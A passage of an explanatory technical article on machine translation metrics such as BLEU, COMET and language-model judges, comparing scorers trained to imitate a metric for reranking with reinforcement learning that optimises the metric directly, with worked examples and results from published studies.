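# Training a scorer to imitate an automatic evaluation metric, and when to optimise the metric directly

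## The metric, the generator and the scorer

An automatic evaluation metric is a fixed procedure that assigns a quality score to machine-written text. Developers of translation, summarisation and dialogue systems use metrics because human evaluation is slow and expensive. The model that writes the text is the *generator*. Developers usually train it to predict the next word, then score its complete outputs with a metric that was not used in training.

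Developers can use the metric to improve a generator's output in two ways. In *direct optimisation*, they adjust the generator's parameters to raise the metric's score, typically with reinforcement learning. Alternatively, they can leave the generator unchanged and train a second model, the *scorer*, to imitate the metric's ratings and choose among several of the generator's outputs. Much of the research on both methods comes from machine translation. That field has had a standard metric since 2001, and its annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a competition that checks metrics against human ratings.

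### What next-word training leaves out

Stahlberg (2019), in *Neural Machine Translation*, writes the generator as a probability distribution over translations $y$ of a source sentence $x$, with one prediction per word:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{j} P(y_j \mid y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}, x)$$

Training raises the probability of a *reference*, a known good answer usually written by a person. The loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the generator gives to each reference word. It is smooth and takes little computation, so it is a convenient *surrogate objective*, a training objective that stands in for the metric. But it gives no partial credit for words with similar meanings. If the reference word is "publish", putting some probability on "release" increases the loss exactly as much as putting the same probability on "banana".

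A generator with ordinary next-word training can rank its own outputs differently from the metric. In *Energy-Based Reranking*, Bhattacharyya, Rooshenas and colleagues (2020) drew 100 translations of each German sentence from such a generator, then ranked each set by the generator's log probability and by the standard metric. For most source sentences, the two rankings were not strongly correlated.

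### BLEU

That standard metric is BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy), which researchers at IBM invented. It measures how many word sequences in an output also occur in the reference. For each sequence length $n$ from one to four, it computes a precision $p_n$, the share of the output's $n$-word sequences that the reference contains. A sequence earns credit at most as often as it occurs in the reference, so "the the the the" does not get full marks. Short outputs would still have an easy time, and a brevity penalty deals with them. With $c$ the length of the output and $r$ the length of the reference,

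$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \times B \times (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad B = \min\left(1,\; e^{\,1 - r/c}\right)$$

Take the reference "The committee will publish its report on Friday", and two outputs to compare with it:

| Output | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The committee will release its report on Friday | 7/8 | 5/7 | 3/6 | 1/5 | 50 |
| The committee will not publish its report on Friday | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 2/6 | 60 |

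The first output is a good translation but loses half the available points because of one synonym. The second scores higher even though it has the opposite meaning.

Such accidents partly average out over a test set, and BLEU's designers meant it for test sets. It pools the counts over all sentences before computing the precisions. A single sentence often shares no four-word sequence with its reference. Then $p_4$ is zero, which makes the whole score zero however many shorter sequences match. Implementations therefore apply smoothing, which replaces zero counts with small positive values. This sentence-level problem matters because a scorer has to learn from ratings of individual sentences.

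BLEU scores depend on how they are computed. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored one English–Finnish system at 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two. Changing how the reference was split into words moved scores by about 1 point on average, and by up to 1.8. A small gain is also unlikely to mean much to readers. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, estimated that two systems must differ by 3.0 BLEU points before human raters would, with 80% confidence, find a significant difference between them.

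### Metrics that use neural networks

Newer metrics replace word matching with a neural network. BERTScore compares words by their vector representations, so a synonym can count as a near match. COMET-22 was trained on human assessors' ratings of earlier WMT translations, and it predicts such ratings from the source, the output and the reference. The related CometKiwi makes the same kind of prediction without the reference. MetricX-25, also trained on human ratings, starts from Gemma 3, a language model with 12 billion parameters.

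A *language-model judge* needs no such training. It is a general-purpose language model prompted to grade the output, and its grade is the metric. The WMT25 organisers gave the same prompt template to twelve models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.

### Three obstacles

Even when the goal is a high metric score, three problems make it hard to train on the metric or use it to pick the best output.

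**There is no gradient.** Neural networks learn by gradient descent. Software computes how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, then adjusts all the parameters to reduce the loss. This doesn't work with BLEU, because a tiny change to a parameter usually leaves the generator's sentence and its score the same, while a larger change alters a word and makes the score jump. A neural metric is differentiable internally, but it takes finished words as input, and gradients can't pass back through the generator's choice of words to its parameters. With a commercial judge, the metric's internals are also inaccessible. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a metric that consists of prompts to GPT-4.1-mini, whose weights OpenAI has not released.

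**References are unavailable at the time of use.** BLEU and COMET-22 need a reference translation, which training data include but a user's request does not. They therefore cannot choose between outputs in a deployed system.

**Each call takes compute.** BLEU only counts words, but CometKiwi runs a network of 550 million parameters on every output, and MetricX-25 runs one of 12 billion. The FACET judge made three passes over the WMT26 test data to grade it once, and each pass covered several hundred thousand outputs. Choosing among candidates multiplies the number of calls. One popular English–German test set has 3,004 sentences, so scoring 100 candidates for each would take about 300,000 calls.

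| Kind of metric | Example | Gradient for the generator | Needs a reference | Cost per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | BLEU | None; the score moves in jumps | Yes | Negligible |
| Vector similarity | BERTScore | Broken at the choice of words | Yes | One pass through a network |
| Trained on human ratings | COMET-22 | Broken at the choice of words | Yes | One pass through a network |
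| Trained, reference-free | CometKiwi | Broken at the choice of words | No | One pass through a network |
| Language-model judge | GPT-4.1 | None if the weights are closed | Usually not | Highest |

The missing gradient is a problem only for training, and the missing reference is a problem mainly for selection. The compute a metric needs matters for both. The reason to imitate a metric therefore depends on the metric. BLEU needs a reference, so a scorer that imitates it makes selection possible when there is none. Imitating a judge reduces the compute that selection takes. CometKiwi can already rank outputs without a reference, so imitating it only makes sense if 550 million parameters are too many.

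### Candidates, reranking and the oracle

The selection procedure starts with *candidates*, several outputs that the generator produces for the same input. Bhattacharyya and colleagues define their scorer as a function $\omega_\theta$ with trainable parameters $\theta$ such that

$$\omega_\theta(y, x) \approx \text{BLEU}(y, y^*)$$

where $y^*$ is the reference. It appears on the right and is absent on the left. The scorer has to estimate, from the source and the candidate alone, how well the candidate would match an answer that the scorer cannot see. *Reranking* means returning the candidate with the highest $\omega_\theta$. The generator's parameters stay as they were.

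Reranking can only return a candidate that the generator has already produced. Its upper limit is the *oracle*, the score obtained by using the metric and the reference to pick the best candidate. In the German–English experiment, the oracle was 67.54, against 33.87 for ordinary decoding. No deployable system could reach the oracle, because it wouldn't have the reference, but the gap shows how much a good scorer could improve on ordinary decoding.

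### The two gaps

Nobody wants BLEU points for their own sake. People want good translations, the metric stands in for that quality, and the scorer stands in for the metric. Write $Q$ for the quality that people want, $M$ for the metric's rating and $S$ for the scorer's, all on one scale. For any candidate,

$$S - Q = \underbrace{(S - M)}_{\text{scorer error}} + \underbrace{(M - Q)}_{\text{metric error}}$$

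Reranking depends only on the order of the candidates, so a scoring error does harm only when it puts a worse candidate above a better one. An error that shifts every candidate's score equally leaves the order unchanged.

*Scorer error* is easy to measure. A developer sets aside some inputs that have references, computes the metric and compares it with the scorer's predictions. Measuring *metric error* requires human raters. A recent estimate comes from WMT25, where Lavie and colleagues measured how well metrics agree with people at two levels, each with a maximum score of 1. System-level agreement measures whether a metric ranks whole translation systems as people do, and segment-level agreement measures whether it orders different translations of the same passage as people do.

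| Metric | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |

Reranking is a segment-level task, and all the entries scored poorly at that level. GPT-4.1, the best entry at comparing systems, scored slightly below a control metric (0.494) that uses only the translation, without the source or a reference. These results call for caution because trained metrics had beaten word overlap in other recent years, the 2025 passages were longer and deliberately difficult, and the organisers have no settled explanation for the reversal. GPT-4.1 also dates from April 2025. Still, a metric can be good enough to compare two systems but much less reliable for choosing between two sentences.

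Metrics work better when they can use a reference translation. MetricX-25 scored 0.727 and 0.539 at the two levels with a reference, and its reference-free version scored 0.681 and 0.524. But a bad reference makes a metric less reliable. BLEU's system-level agreement was about 0.15 lower in language pairs where raters ranked the human reference in the middle than in pairs where they ranked it first.

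Metric error also depends on how developers use the metric. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that their automatic ranking might favour systems that rerank their outputs with quality metrics, and said that the human ranking would replace it. When Lavie and colleagues kept only systems unlikely to have tuned on metrics, COMET-22's system-level agreement rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU's, at 0.769, hardly moved. The remaining systems were mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services, so tuning may not explain the whole rise. The result is still consistent with an effect of tuning, since COMET, unlike BLEU, is a common tuning target today.

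Scorer error can offset metric error. In the committee example, a scorer without the reference has no information about the translator's choice of "publish", so after training on many sentences it will probably rate "release" about as highly. That is scorer error, and it cancels some of BLEU's metric error. The sentence with the stray "not" is more worrying, because a scorer that reproduced BLEU's 60 would have no scorer error there but would favour a translation that means the opposite of the original.

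### Reward models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to make a language model follow people's preferences, a *reward model* rates the model's outputs and training pushes those ratings up. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that a reward model is the same kind of object as a learned metric. Both score the quality of generated text, learn from human judgements, and can come to rely on accidental features such as length or a confident tone. Researchers also used BLEU and similar metrics as rewards before they had dedicated reward models, and one learned metric, BLEURT, went from publication to a WMT evaluation to use as a reward within about a year.

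Metrics and reward models differ mostly in scope. A metric tends to cover one task and return a score on a continuous scale. A reward model has to judge responses to nearly everything users ask for, including whether the model should have refused, and many reward models only compare pairs of outputs. Researchers also work on the two in near isolation. In Gehrmann's citation counts, fewer than 10% of references cross between the fields.

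To show the downside of this, Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, by then three years old, on the hard translation part of a reward-model benchmark, which tests whether a model picks the translation that human raters preferred. It got 86% right for English into Chinese, against 80% for the much larger GPT-4o. Into English it got 59%, against GPT-4o's 77% from Chinese and 71% from German. So the small metric is competitive in some directions, which is a weaker result than the paper's framing suggests. A second test gives stronger evidence. In judging whether a summary is faithful to its article, a dedicated trained metric beat every prompted model, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those two agreed with each other 89% of the time, while human raters agreed only 73% of the time, so a second prompted model may repeat the first one's mistakes.

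Whether a reward model has one or both of the two gaps depends on where its training labels come from. A reward model that learns directly from human preferences has a single gap to people's judgement, as COMET-22 does. But developers often use metrics or language-model judges to produce the labels, and the reward model is then a scorer in the full sense, with both gaps. Gehrmann notes that reward-model researchers pay little attention to which metrics they use for this.

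## Optimising the metric directly

Reinforcement learning treats a BLEU score, a judge's grade or a reward model's rating as a single number attached to a finished output. Because it never differentiates that number, it works with metrics that have no gradient. However, developers have to generate a lot of text, and the estimated gradient used to train the generator is so noisy that researchers have disputed whether generators learn from the metric at all.

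### The policy gradient

Reinforcement-learning researchers call the generator the *policy*. The aim is to raise the score that it gets on average when it samples outputs from its own distribution. Write $M(y)$ for the metric's rating of output $y$, compared with a reference if the metric needs one. The objective is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{y} P_\theta(y \mid x)\, M(y)$$

BLEU moves in jumps, but $J$ is smooth, because a small change to a parameter shifts the probability of every output slightly. The difficulty is the sum, which runs over every possible output. Since $\nabla P = P\, \nabla \log P$, the gradient can take a more convenient form:

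$$\nabla J = \sum_{y} M(y)\, \nabla P_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta}\big[\, M(y)\, \nabla \log P_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

This is an average over the generator's own outputs, so a sample can estimate it. The training program draws an output, scores it, and adjusts the parameters to raise that output's log probability, with a step proportional to the score. Apart from the weighting, this is next-word training with the generator's own sentence in place of the reference. The basic algorithm is called REINFORCE.

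BLEU is never negative, so this update pushes up every output it samples, good or bad, and good ones only get a harder push. The usual fix is to subtract a *baseline* $b$, roughly the score to expect for that input:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \big(M(y) - b\big)\, \nabla \log P_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Outputs that score above the baseline $b$ become more likely and the others less likely. Subtracting $b$ leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as $b$ does not depend on the sampled output, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and so $\sum_y \nabla P_\theta(y \mid x) = 0$. A good choice of $b$ reduces the noise in the gradient estimate.

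Suppose the generator samples the two committee translations from the previous section, with a baseline of 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. The update makes the correct translation with "release" less likely because it scored 0.50, and the one with the stray "not" more likely because it scored 0.60. Direct optimisation avoids scorer error, but the generator still learns the metric error.

### Minimum risk training

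A single sample gives a poor estimate. *Minimum risk training* draws a set $S$ of several outputs for the same input and shares out the probability within the set:

$$\tilde{J}(\theta) = \sum_{y \in S} Q(y)\, M(y), \qquad Q(y) = \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y' \in S} P_\theta(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ controls how much the generator's own preferences count. At 0.005, a common setting, an output a thousand times likelier than another gets only about 3.5% more weight. Since the weights $Q$ sum to 1, one member of the set can only gain at the expense of the others. The gradient makes this explicit:

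$$\nabla \tilde{J} = \alpha \sum_{y \in S} Q(y)\,\big(M(y) - \bar{M}\big)\, \nabla \log P_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\bar{M}$ is the average score of the set under $Q$, so the method comes with a baseline built in.

Minimum risk training does not exactly maximise the expected score. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) proved this in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* with a small counterexample. It has three possible outputs, with scores 1, 0 and 0.5 and probabilities $\theta$, $2\theta^2$ and the remainder. The expected score peaks at $\theta = 0.25$, but minimum risk training with two samples settles near 0.295. The loss in this example is small, with the expected score falling only from about 0.563 to 0.560. Still, the method lacks the guarantee that REINFORCE has, so the argument for using it is empirical.

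### Where the expense and the noise come from

Next-word training reuses a fixed set of references, but a policy-gradient step starts by generating text one word at a time. The policy gradient is an average over outputs of the *current* generator, so once the parameters change, training needs new samples and new scores. If a language-model judge supplies the reward, it has to grade every sample during training. A scorer for reranking can instead learn from candidates that the generator produced once.

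In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) trained an English–French model on 96 GPUs for about 6 days with ordinary training, then refined it with reinforcement learning for about 3 more days. The ordinary training took roughly two million steps and the refinement 400,000. If the hardware was the same, each refinement step took about two and a half times as long. For each source sentence, the program drew 15 translations to estimate the baseline.

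The reward is also sparse, because a sentence involves tens of word choices but gets only one score. When "release" halves the committee sentence's BLEU score, the update treats all eight words alike, including the seven that match the reference. *Reward shaping* is meant to address this by rewarding each word by the change in BLEU it causes, so that the rewards add up to the final score. Wu, Tian and colleagues tested this on three large translation tasks in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2018), and it added at most 0.05 BLEU.

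They also trained a small network to predict the baseline, but this did not help either. They attribute this to the generator putting most of its probability on a few similar outputs, so that even one sample represents the average fairly well. Mixing in the ordinary next-word loss did help, and the best mixture raised English–German from 27.02 to 27.48 BLEU and Chinese–English from 24.29 to 25.04. These gains are well below the 3.0 points that Lavie and colleagues estimated human raters need to notice a difference reliably, though that estimate comes from much later systems.

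If a generator's samples are nearly all alike, the noise is low, but the generator also has little chance of discovering anything better, because a policy gradient can only reward outputs the generator produces. The 2018 experiments show a mild form of this problem. When used to choose outputs to score, random sampling beat beam search, which keeps only the most probable partial sentences, by 0.16 to 0.28 BLEU.

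Choshen and colleagues measured how severe the problem could become. They simulated a single word choice from a vocabulary of 30,715, starting from the real probabilities of a trained translation model. The correct word earned a reward of 2, the ten initially likeliest words earned 1 and all others earned nothing. If the correct word started in second place, REINFORCE made it the favourite within 100,000 steps. From third or fourth place it did not get there. From further down, its probability hardly moved even after a million steps, which is about as many as a real training run contains. In a real German–English model, the correct word was fourth or lower in about half the cases where the model's first choice was wrong. (Here "correct" means the word in the reference, so some of those first choices were probably fine.)

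### Does the generator learn from the reward?

These simulations led Choshen and colleagues to run a simple control experiment. They refined the German–English model with REINFORCE and a BLEU reward, and its score on the test set rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, the score rose to 30.72.

A constant reward contains no information about translation, so something else must have produced the gain. The paper suggests *peakiness*, meaning that training sharpened the model's distribution over words. On average, the updates from a constant reward should cancel out, but this depends on rare draws of unlikely words, which push hard against sharpening. Most draws pick a word that was already likely and make it slightly likelier, so most steps in a short run sharpen the distribution. In the run with the BLEU reward, the average entropy of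 the model's word choices, a measure of how spread out they are, fell from 3.45 to 2.82. Earlier work on text generation had found that sharpening alone can improve scores. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning in translation mostly reshuffles the generator's top few choices, and that reranking might achieve the same thing more easily.

In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) objected that the experiment gave the model almost nothing to learn, because it had already trained on the same kind of data with references. They compared two German–English setups. In one, the model trained on a collection of talks and then went through reinforcement learning on the same collection. In the other, the model trained on a different collection, WMT15, and was first given the talks during reinforcement learning, with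 BLEU scores but not the references.

| Training | BLEU, familiar data | BLEU, new domain |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| Policy gradient, BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| Policy gradient, BLEU reward with average-score baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training, 5 samples | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Next-word training on the references | – | 29.38 |

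In the new domain, the reward matters. The best policy-gradient variant gained 4.5 points and minimum risk training gained 6.7. With a constant reward, scores fell during training, so the table's figure for this setting is apparently the starting model's score. A learning rate ten times smaller prevented this decline and gave an average gain of 0.09.

The constant reward also sharpened the distribution more than any of the informative rewards did. On the study's measure, the probability of the most likely word rose by 115%, compared with 89% for the plain policy gradient. If a sharper distribution improved translation, this run should have done best, but it did not. Translation did improve when rewards could go negative, so that training could push the model away from bad outputs. The baseline and minimum risk training both allow this.

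This is good evidence that a generator can learn from the metric, and it refutes the strong claim in the 2019 paper. The disagreement is not fully resolved, because even on familiar data Kiegeland and Kreutzer got a gain of 0.01 from the constant reward, whereas the earlier experiment got 0.41. Differences in set-up probably explain the gap, but this is untested. A narrower version of the criticism is also still valid. When the generator has already learned from the data, direct optimisation adds about half a BLEU point, and without a constant-reward control it is hard to know what caused that gain.

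Next-word training on the references (last row of the table) beat every form of reinforcement learning by more than 2 points, and it needs no sampling. Using BLEU as a reward requires those same references, so in a real project the policy gradient makes most sense when the reward comes from something else, such as human feedback or a metric that works without references.

### Google's human ratings

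Direct optimisation might raise the metric without benefiting readers. Wu and colleagues at Google tested this with human raters, which few of the other experiments did.

Their reward was GLEU, a variant of BLEU for single sentences. It pools all sequences of one to four words, computes the share of the output's sequences that match the reference and the share of the reference's sequences that match the output, and takes the lower of the two. This avoids the zero scores that BLEU gives to many single sentences. But GLEU still misranks the committee translations as BLEU does, giving 0.67 to the one with the stray "not" and 0.62 to the one with "release".

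On English–French, reinforcement learning raised the average single model from 38.95 to 39.92 BLEU. On English–German the score slipped from 24.67 to 24.60, despite a gain of about 0.4 on the development data. Google then combined eight English–French models, and raters scored the translations from 0 to 6:

| English–French translations | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models, before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
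| Eight models, after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | – | 4.82 |

The paper offers three possible reasons why raters saw no benefit from the 0.81 BLEU gain: the sample was small, at 500 sentences; the gain may be too small for raters to notice; or BLEU may not match what people value. The experiment didn't test these explanations separately, so it doesn't show that optimising BLEU is useless. Google left reinforcement learning out of its experiments on production data.

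In the same paper, Google also adjusted how the trained model searches for its output, by correcting for length and penalising translations that skip part of the source. On the development data, this raised the ordinary model from 30.3 to 31.4 BLEU, but the reinforcement-learning model only from 32.0 to 32.2. Reinforcement learning added 1.7 points without these adjustments and 0.8 with them, so about half of the gain from three days of training was also available from a better rule for choosing among the model's outputs.

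### The older choice in statistical translation

Translation researchers faced a version of this choice before neural networks. Statistical systems scored each candidate translation by a weighted sum of features, $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x}$, where the features $\mathbf{x}$ included the probability of its phrases and the fluency of the result. Tuning the system meant finding good weights $\mathbf{w}$.

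Och (2003), in *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation*, set out the direct method. The system produces a list of its best candidates for each sentence, the tuner picks the weights whose top-scoring candidates get the highest BLEU, and the two steps repeat with the new weights. This needs no gradient. If only one weight varies, each candidate's score is a straight line in that weight, and the top-scoring candidate changes only where two lines cross. BLEU is constant between crossings, so the tuner can check every interval and pick a weight from the best one. Och, Thayer and Uszkoreit (2008), in *Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation*, describe this as computing the exact error surface for a given set of candidates.

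The method is exact only for the candidates in its list. Chung and Galley point out in *Direct Error Rate Minimization for Statistical Machine Translation* that a list of the best few gives an incomplete view of what the system could produce. The more pressing problem was the number of features the method could handle. Haddow, Arun and Koehn (2011) put the limit at 20 to 30 in *SampleRank Training for Phrase-Based Machine Translation*, and also found the method unstable.

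*Tuning as Ranking* (Hopkins and May, 2011) keeps the loop but changes the goal. Its method, pairwise ranking optimisation (PRO), tries to put candidates in the same order as the metric does, whereas Och's method uses only the top candidate. If one candidate has features $\mathbf{x}$ and another has $\mathbf{x}'$, then $\mathbf{w} \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{x}')$ should be positive exactly when the metric rates the first one higher. This is a binary classification problem, so any standard linear classifier can learn the weights $\mathbf{w}$. In the paper's example, "he goes not" has features (2, 4) and "she not go" has (6, 1). The metric rates "he goes not" higher, so the difference (−4, 3) becomes a positive training example and (4, −3) a negative one.

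Enumerating all pairs would produce billions of examples, so PRO draws 5,000 random pairs per sentence, drops those whose scores differ by less than 0.05 and keeps the 50 with the largest differences. Because it compares single sentences, it has to label the pairs with a smoothed sentence-level approximation of BLEU, whereas Och's method can use BLEU itself, computed over the whole tuning set.

PRO lost little by this, as the test scores on three language pairs and two kinds of system show:

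| Language and system | Och's method, 15–19 features | PRO, same features | PRO, 277–6,333 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu–English, phrase-based | 17.7 | 18.2 | 18.1 |
| Arabic–English, phrase-based | 41.2 | 41.1 | 41.9 |
| Chinese–English, phrase-based | 22.2 | 22.5 | 22.7 |
| Urdu–English, syntax-based | 21.4 | 22.2 | 22.8 |
| Arabic–English, syntax-based | 39.0 | 39.0 | 40.3 |
| Chinese–English, syntax-based | 22.7 | 22.9 | 23.5 |

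With the same features, PRO scored between 0.1 BLEU points lower and 0.8 higher than Och's method, which optimises BLEU directly. With the larger feature sets, Och's method fell to nearly 0 BLEU, while PRO usually improved further. In a synthetic test where the right weights were known, PRO recovered them almost perfectly with up to 1,000 features, and its optimisation step ran two to three times faster. PRO's results varied from run to run because it sampled pairs at random. *APRO* (Dreyer and Dong, 2015) later removed that variation by efficiently ranking all the pairs.

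So learning the metric's ranking barely lowered the metric score. The comparison is a limited guide to neural systems. Och's method failed at scale because it searches along one line at a time, and policy gradients don't have that weakness. PRO also changed the generator's weights, whereas a separate scorer leaves them unchanged. But the comparison showed that a metric's ordering of candidates is a usable training signal, and is easier to learn from than the score of the top candidate.

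### BLEU as a reward for language models

Reinforcement learning is now a routine part of training language models. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) went back to BLEU as a reward and used it to teach models to follow general instructions, a task for which most researchers had considered it useless. They first checked how often BLEU agreed with people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers. With five references written by strong language models, it agreed 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for a reward model with 8 billion parameters and 65.1% for always choosing the longer answer.

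They trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that takes its baseline from a group of outputs for the same prompt. If output $k$ has reward $r_k$, and the group's rewards have mean $\bar{r}$ and standard deviation $s$, its update is proportional to

$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Each group had eight outputs, and the 5,000 training prompts were those where the starting model's BLEU was lowest. A language-model judge, GPT-4.1-mini, graded the results on four benchmarks. The averages out of 100 were:

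| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| GRPO, BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Next-word training, same number of steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

The random reward, the modern counterpart of the constant reward, had almost no effect on the larger Qwen model and harmed the smaller one, so these models did learn from BLEU. BLEU also came close to the reward model on two of the three generators. Two human annotators judged the BLEU-trained 7B model's answers at least as good as those of the 7B model trained with the reward model in 67.5% and 52.5% of 120 comparisons. This support is weaker than it sounds because ties count in BLEU's favour and the annotators were co-authors, although they had not seen any outputs beforehand.

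The result in the bottom row is similar to the one from domain adaptation. With the same number of steps, next-word training on the references did better than the BLEU reward on both Qwen models and about equally well on Llama. The paper notes that no comparison between the two methods is strictly fair, and next-word training for one pass over the data did worse on Qwen. The BLEU-trained model was also more factually accurate on two of three question sets. Still, when good references are available, next-word training on them is a strong and simple alternative to reinforcement learning.

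The results also depended heavily on the prompts and references. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts, training on the hardest prompts brought the 7B model to 45.3, while training on the easiest left it at 33.4, below its starting point. Using references from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which writes very long answers, brought it only to 34.6. The BLEU-trained 7B model also opened 27% of its answers with "Certainly!", which appears in fewer than 1% of the references. Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified a tendency from pretraining. That would fit the older finding that policy gradients favour what a generator already tends to produce.

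BLEU's speed is a modest advantage. The fastest BLEU implementation scored one answer in 0.8 milliseconds, while the 8-billion-parameter reward model took 39. At those speeds, scoring the 40,000 answers in one training run takes about half a minute with BLEU and 26 minutes with the reward model. All the experiments together used 1,357 GPU hours.

*TensorBLEU* (Filipek, 2025) made the calculation faster still for use inside a training loop. Standard software copies the outputs from the GPU to the CPU and scores them one at a time. TensorBLEU stays on the GPU, lists the word sequences that occur in the current batch and counts them for all outputs at once. For 256 outputs of 1,024 tokens (words or word fragments) each, this cut the time from 764 milliseconds to 19 on an A100, a data-centre GPU. The scores depend on how a particular model splits text into tokens, so they can guide training but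 are unsuitable for published comparisons. Filipek timed only the metric. Generating outputs of that length requires 1,024 successive passes through the model. With a large model, this takes far longer than 764 milliseconds, so a faster BLEU saves only a small part of the total time.

A group baseline provides no gradient when all the outputs in a group earn the same reward, because every $r_k$ then equals $\bar{r}$ and the differences are all zero. In *RLRank* (2026), Palchaudhuri and Yashwanth used GRPO to teach small language models to rank documents by relevance to a query, with rewards from a stronger ranking model. Training stalled whenever the rewards in a group were identical, which they fixed with a method they call partial reward shaping. A model with 1 billion parameters then scored 0.854 out of 1 on a standard measure of ranking quality after 515 steps, about 3% of a full run.

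Text metrics can cause the same deadlock. Unsmoothed BLEU gives many individual sentences a score of zero, so a whole group of weak translations can tie. A judge that grades in whole points from 1 to 5 will often give good outputs the same score.

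## Training the scorer: candidates, labels and loss

When the generator stays fixed, developers can produce and rate every output before they train the scorer. Training is then ordinary supervised learning, but developers still have to decide which candidates to use, how to turn the ratings into a training target and when to stop. Four systems from 2020 to 2022 made these decisions differently, and their papers tested many of the choices one at a time.

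### The procedure

1. The generator produces a list of candidates for each training input.
2. The metric compares each candidate with the reference and gives it a score.
3. The developer removes the reference and keeps the input, the candidates and their scores.
4. The scorer reads the input together with one candidate and outputs a number. Gradient descent adjusts the scorer until its numbers agree with the metric's scores, in whatever sense the loss defines.
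5. At intervals, the scorer picks one candidate for each of a set of held-out inputs, and the metric rates the picks. The developer keeps the version of the scorer whose picks rate highest.

Step 5 is needed because a scorer can get better at predicting ratings without getting better at picking the best candidate. Vassertail and Levy (2022) ran this check every 200 training steps, with five candidates per sentence, in *A Simple Baseline for Beam Search Reranking*. On Romanian–English, their finished scorer agreed with BLEU across the whole list much better than the generator's probabilities did, but its top picks were only slightly better than the generator's.

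In Vassertail and Levy's method, BLEUR, the scorer is a copy of the generator with a new output layer, so it has no more parameters than the generator and uses no extra training text. Bhattacharyya and colleagues instead put a small trainable network on top of BERT, a pretrained language model whose parameters they kept frozen at this stage. They call the scorer's output an energy, which is low for good translations. For their scorer, DrNMT, Lee, Auli and Ranzato (2021) trained all 270 million parameters of XLM-R, a model pretrained on text in 100 languages, as described in *Discriminative Reranking for Neural Machine Translation*.

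In *Metric-guided Distillation*, He, Gong and colleagues (2022) worked on a different task, in which a generator has to write a sentence about an everyday scene that connects a few given concepts, such as "eye, hang, head, shut, squeeze". A search program finds 100 related sentences as candidates in a collection of 3.8 million, and a scorer picks two for the generator to read. He, Gong and colleagues train the scorer to prefer sentences with a high BLEU score against the reference answers. They judge the scorer by what the generator then writes.

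| System | Candidates in training | Scorer starts from | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEUR | Up to 203 per source: random samples, two search outputs and the reference | The generator | Regression on the score |
| Energy-based reranking | Random samples | BERT | Pairwise margin |
| DrNMT | The 50 best from beam search | XLM-R | Softmax over the scores |
| Metric-guided distillation | 10 retrieved sentences and one reference | BERT | ListMLE, order only |

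### Four losses on one list

Suppose the generator produces five candidates, A to E, and the metric rates them 0.62, 0.55, 0.40, 0.38 and 0.10. Let $m_i$ be the metric's rating of candidate $i$, and let $s_i$ be the scorer's raw output for that candidate, which can be any real number.

BLEUR uses regression. It converts the raw output into a prediction between 0 and 1, $q_i = 1/(1+e^{-s_i})$, and applies the loss

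$$\ell = m_i \log\frac{m_i}{q_i} + (1-m_i)\log\frac{1-m_i}{1-q_i}$$

This is zero when $q_i = m_i$ and positive otherwise. The training targets for the example are the five ratings. Regression preserves their order, the gaps between them and their absolute level. The level mostly reflects how hard the sentence is to translate, which affects all five candidates alike. The scorer has to learn the level even though it doesn't help choose between them.

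Energy-based reranking compares two candidates at a time. Let $h$ be the one with the higher rating and $l$ the one with the lower. With $s = -E$, where $E$ is the energy,

$$\ell = \max\big(0,\; \alpha\,(m_h - m_l) - (s_h - s_l)\big)$$

The scorer has to score $h$ above $l$ by a margin proportional to the difference in their ratings. If $\alpha = 4$, A must lead B by 0.28, C must lead D by only 0.08, and A must lead E by 2.08. (Bhattacharyya and colleagues used $\alpha = 10$; 4 suits the scale of this example.) The loss is zero once the lead is large enough, so the method preserves the order and a minimum gap for each pair. It doesn't constrain the absolute level of the scores because only differences enter the formula.

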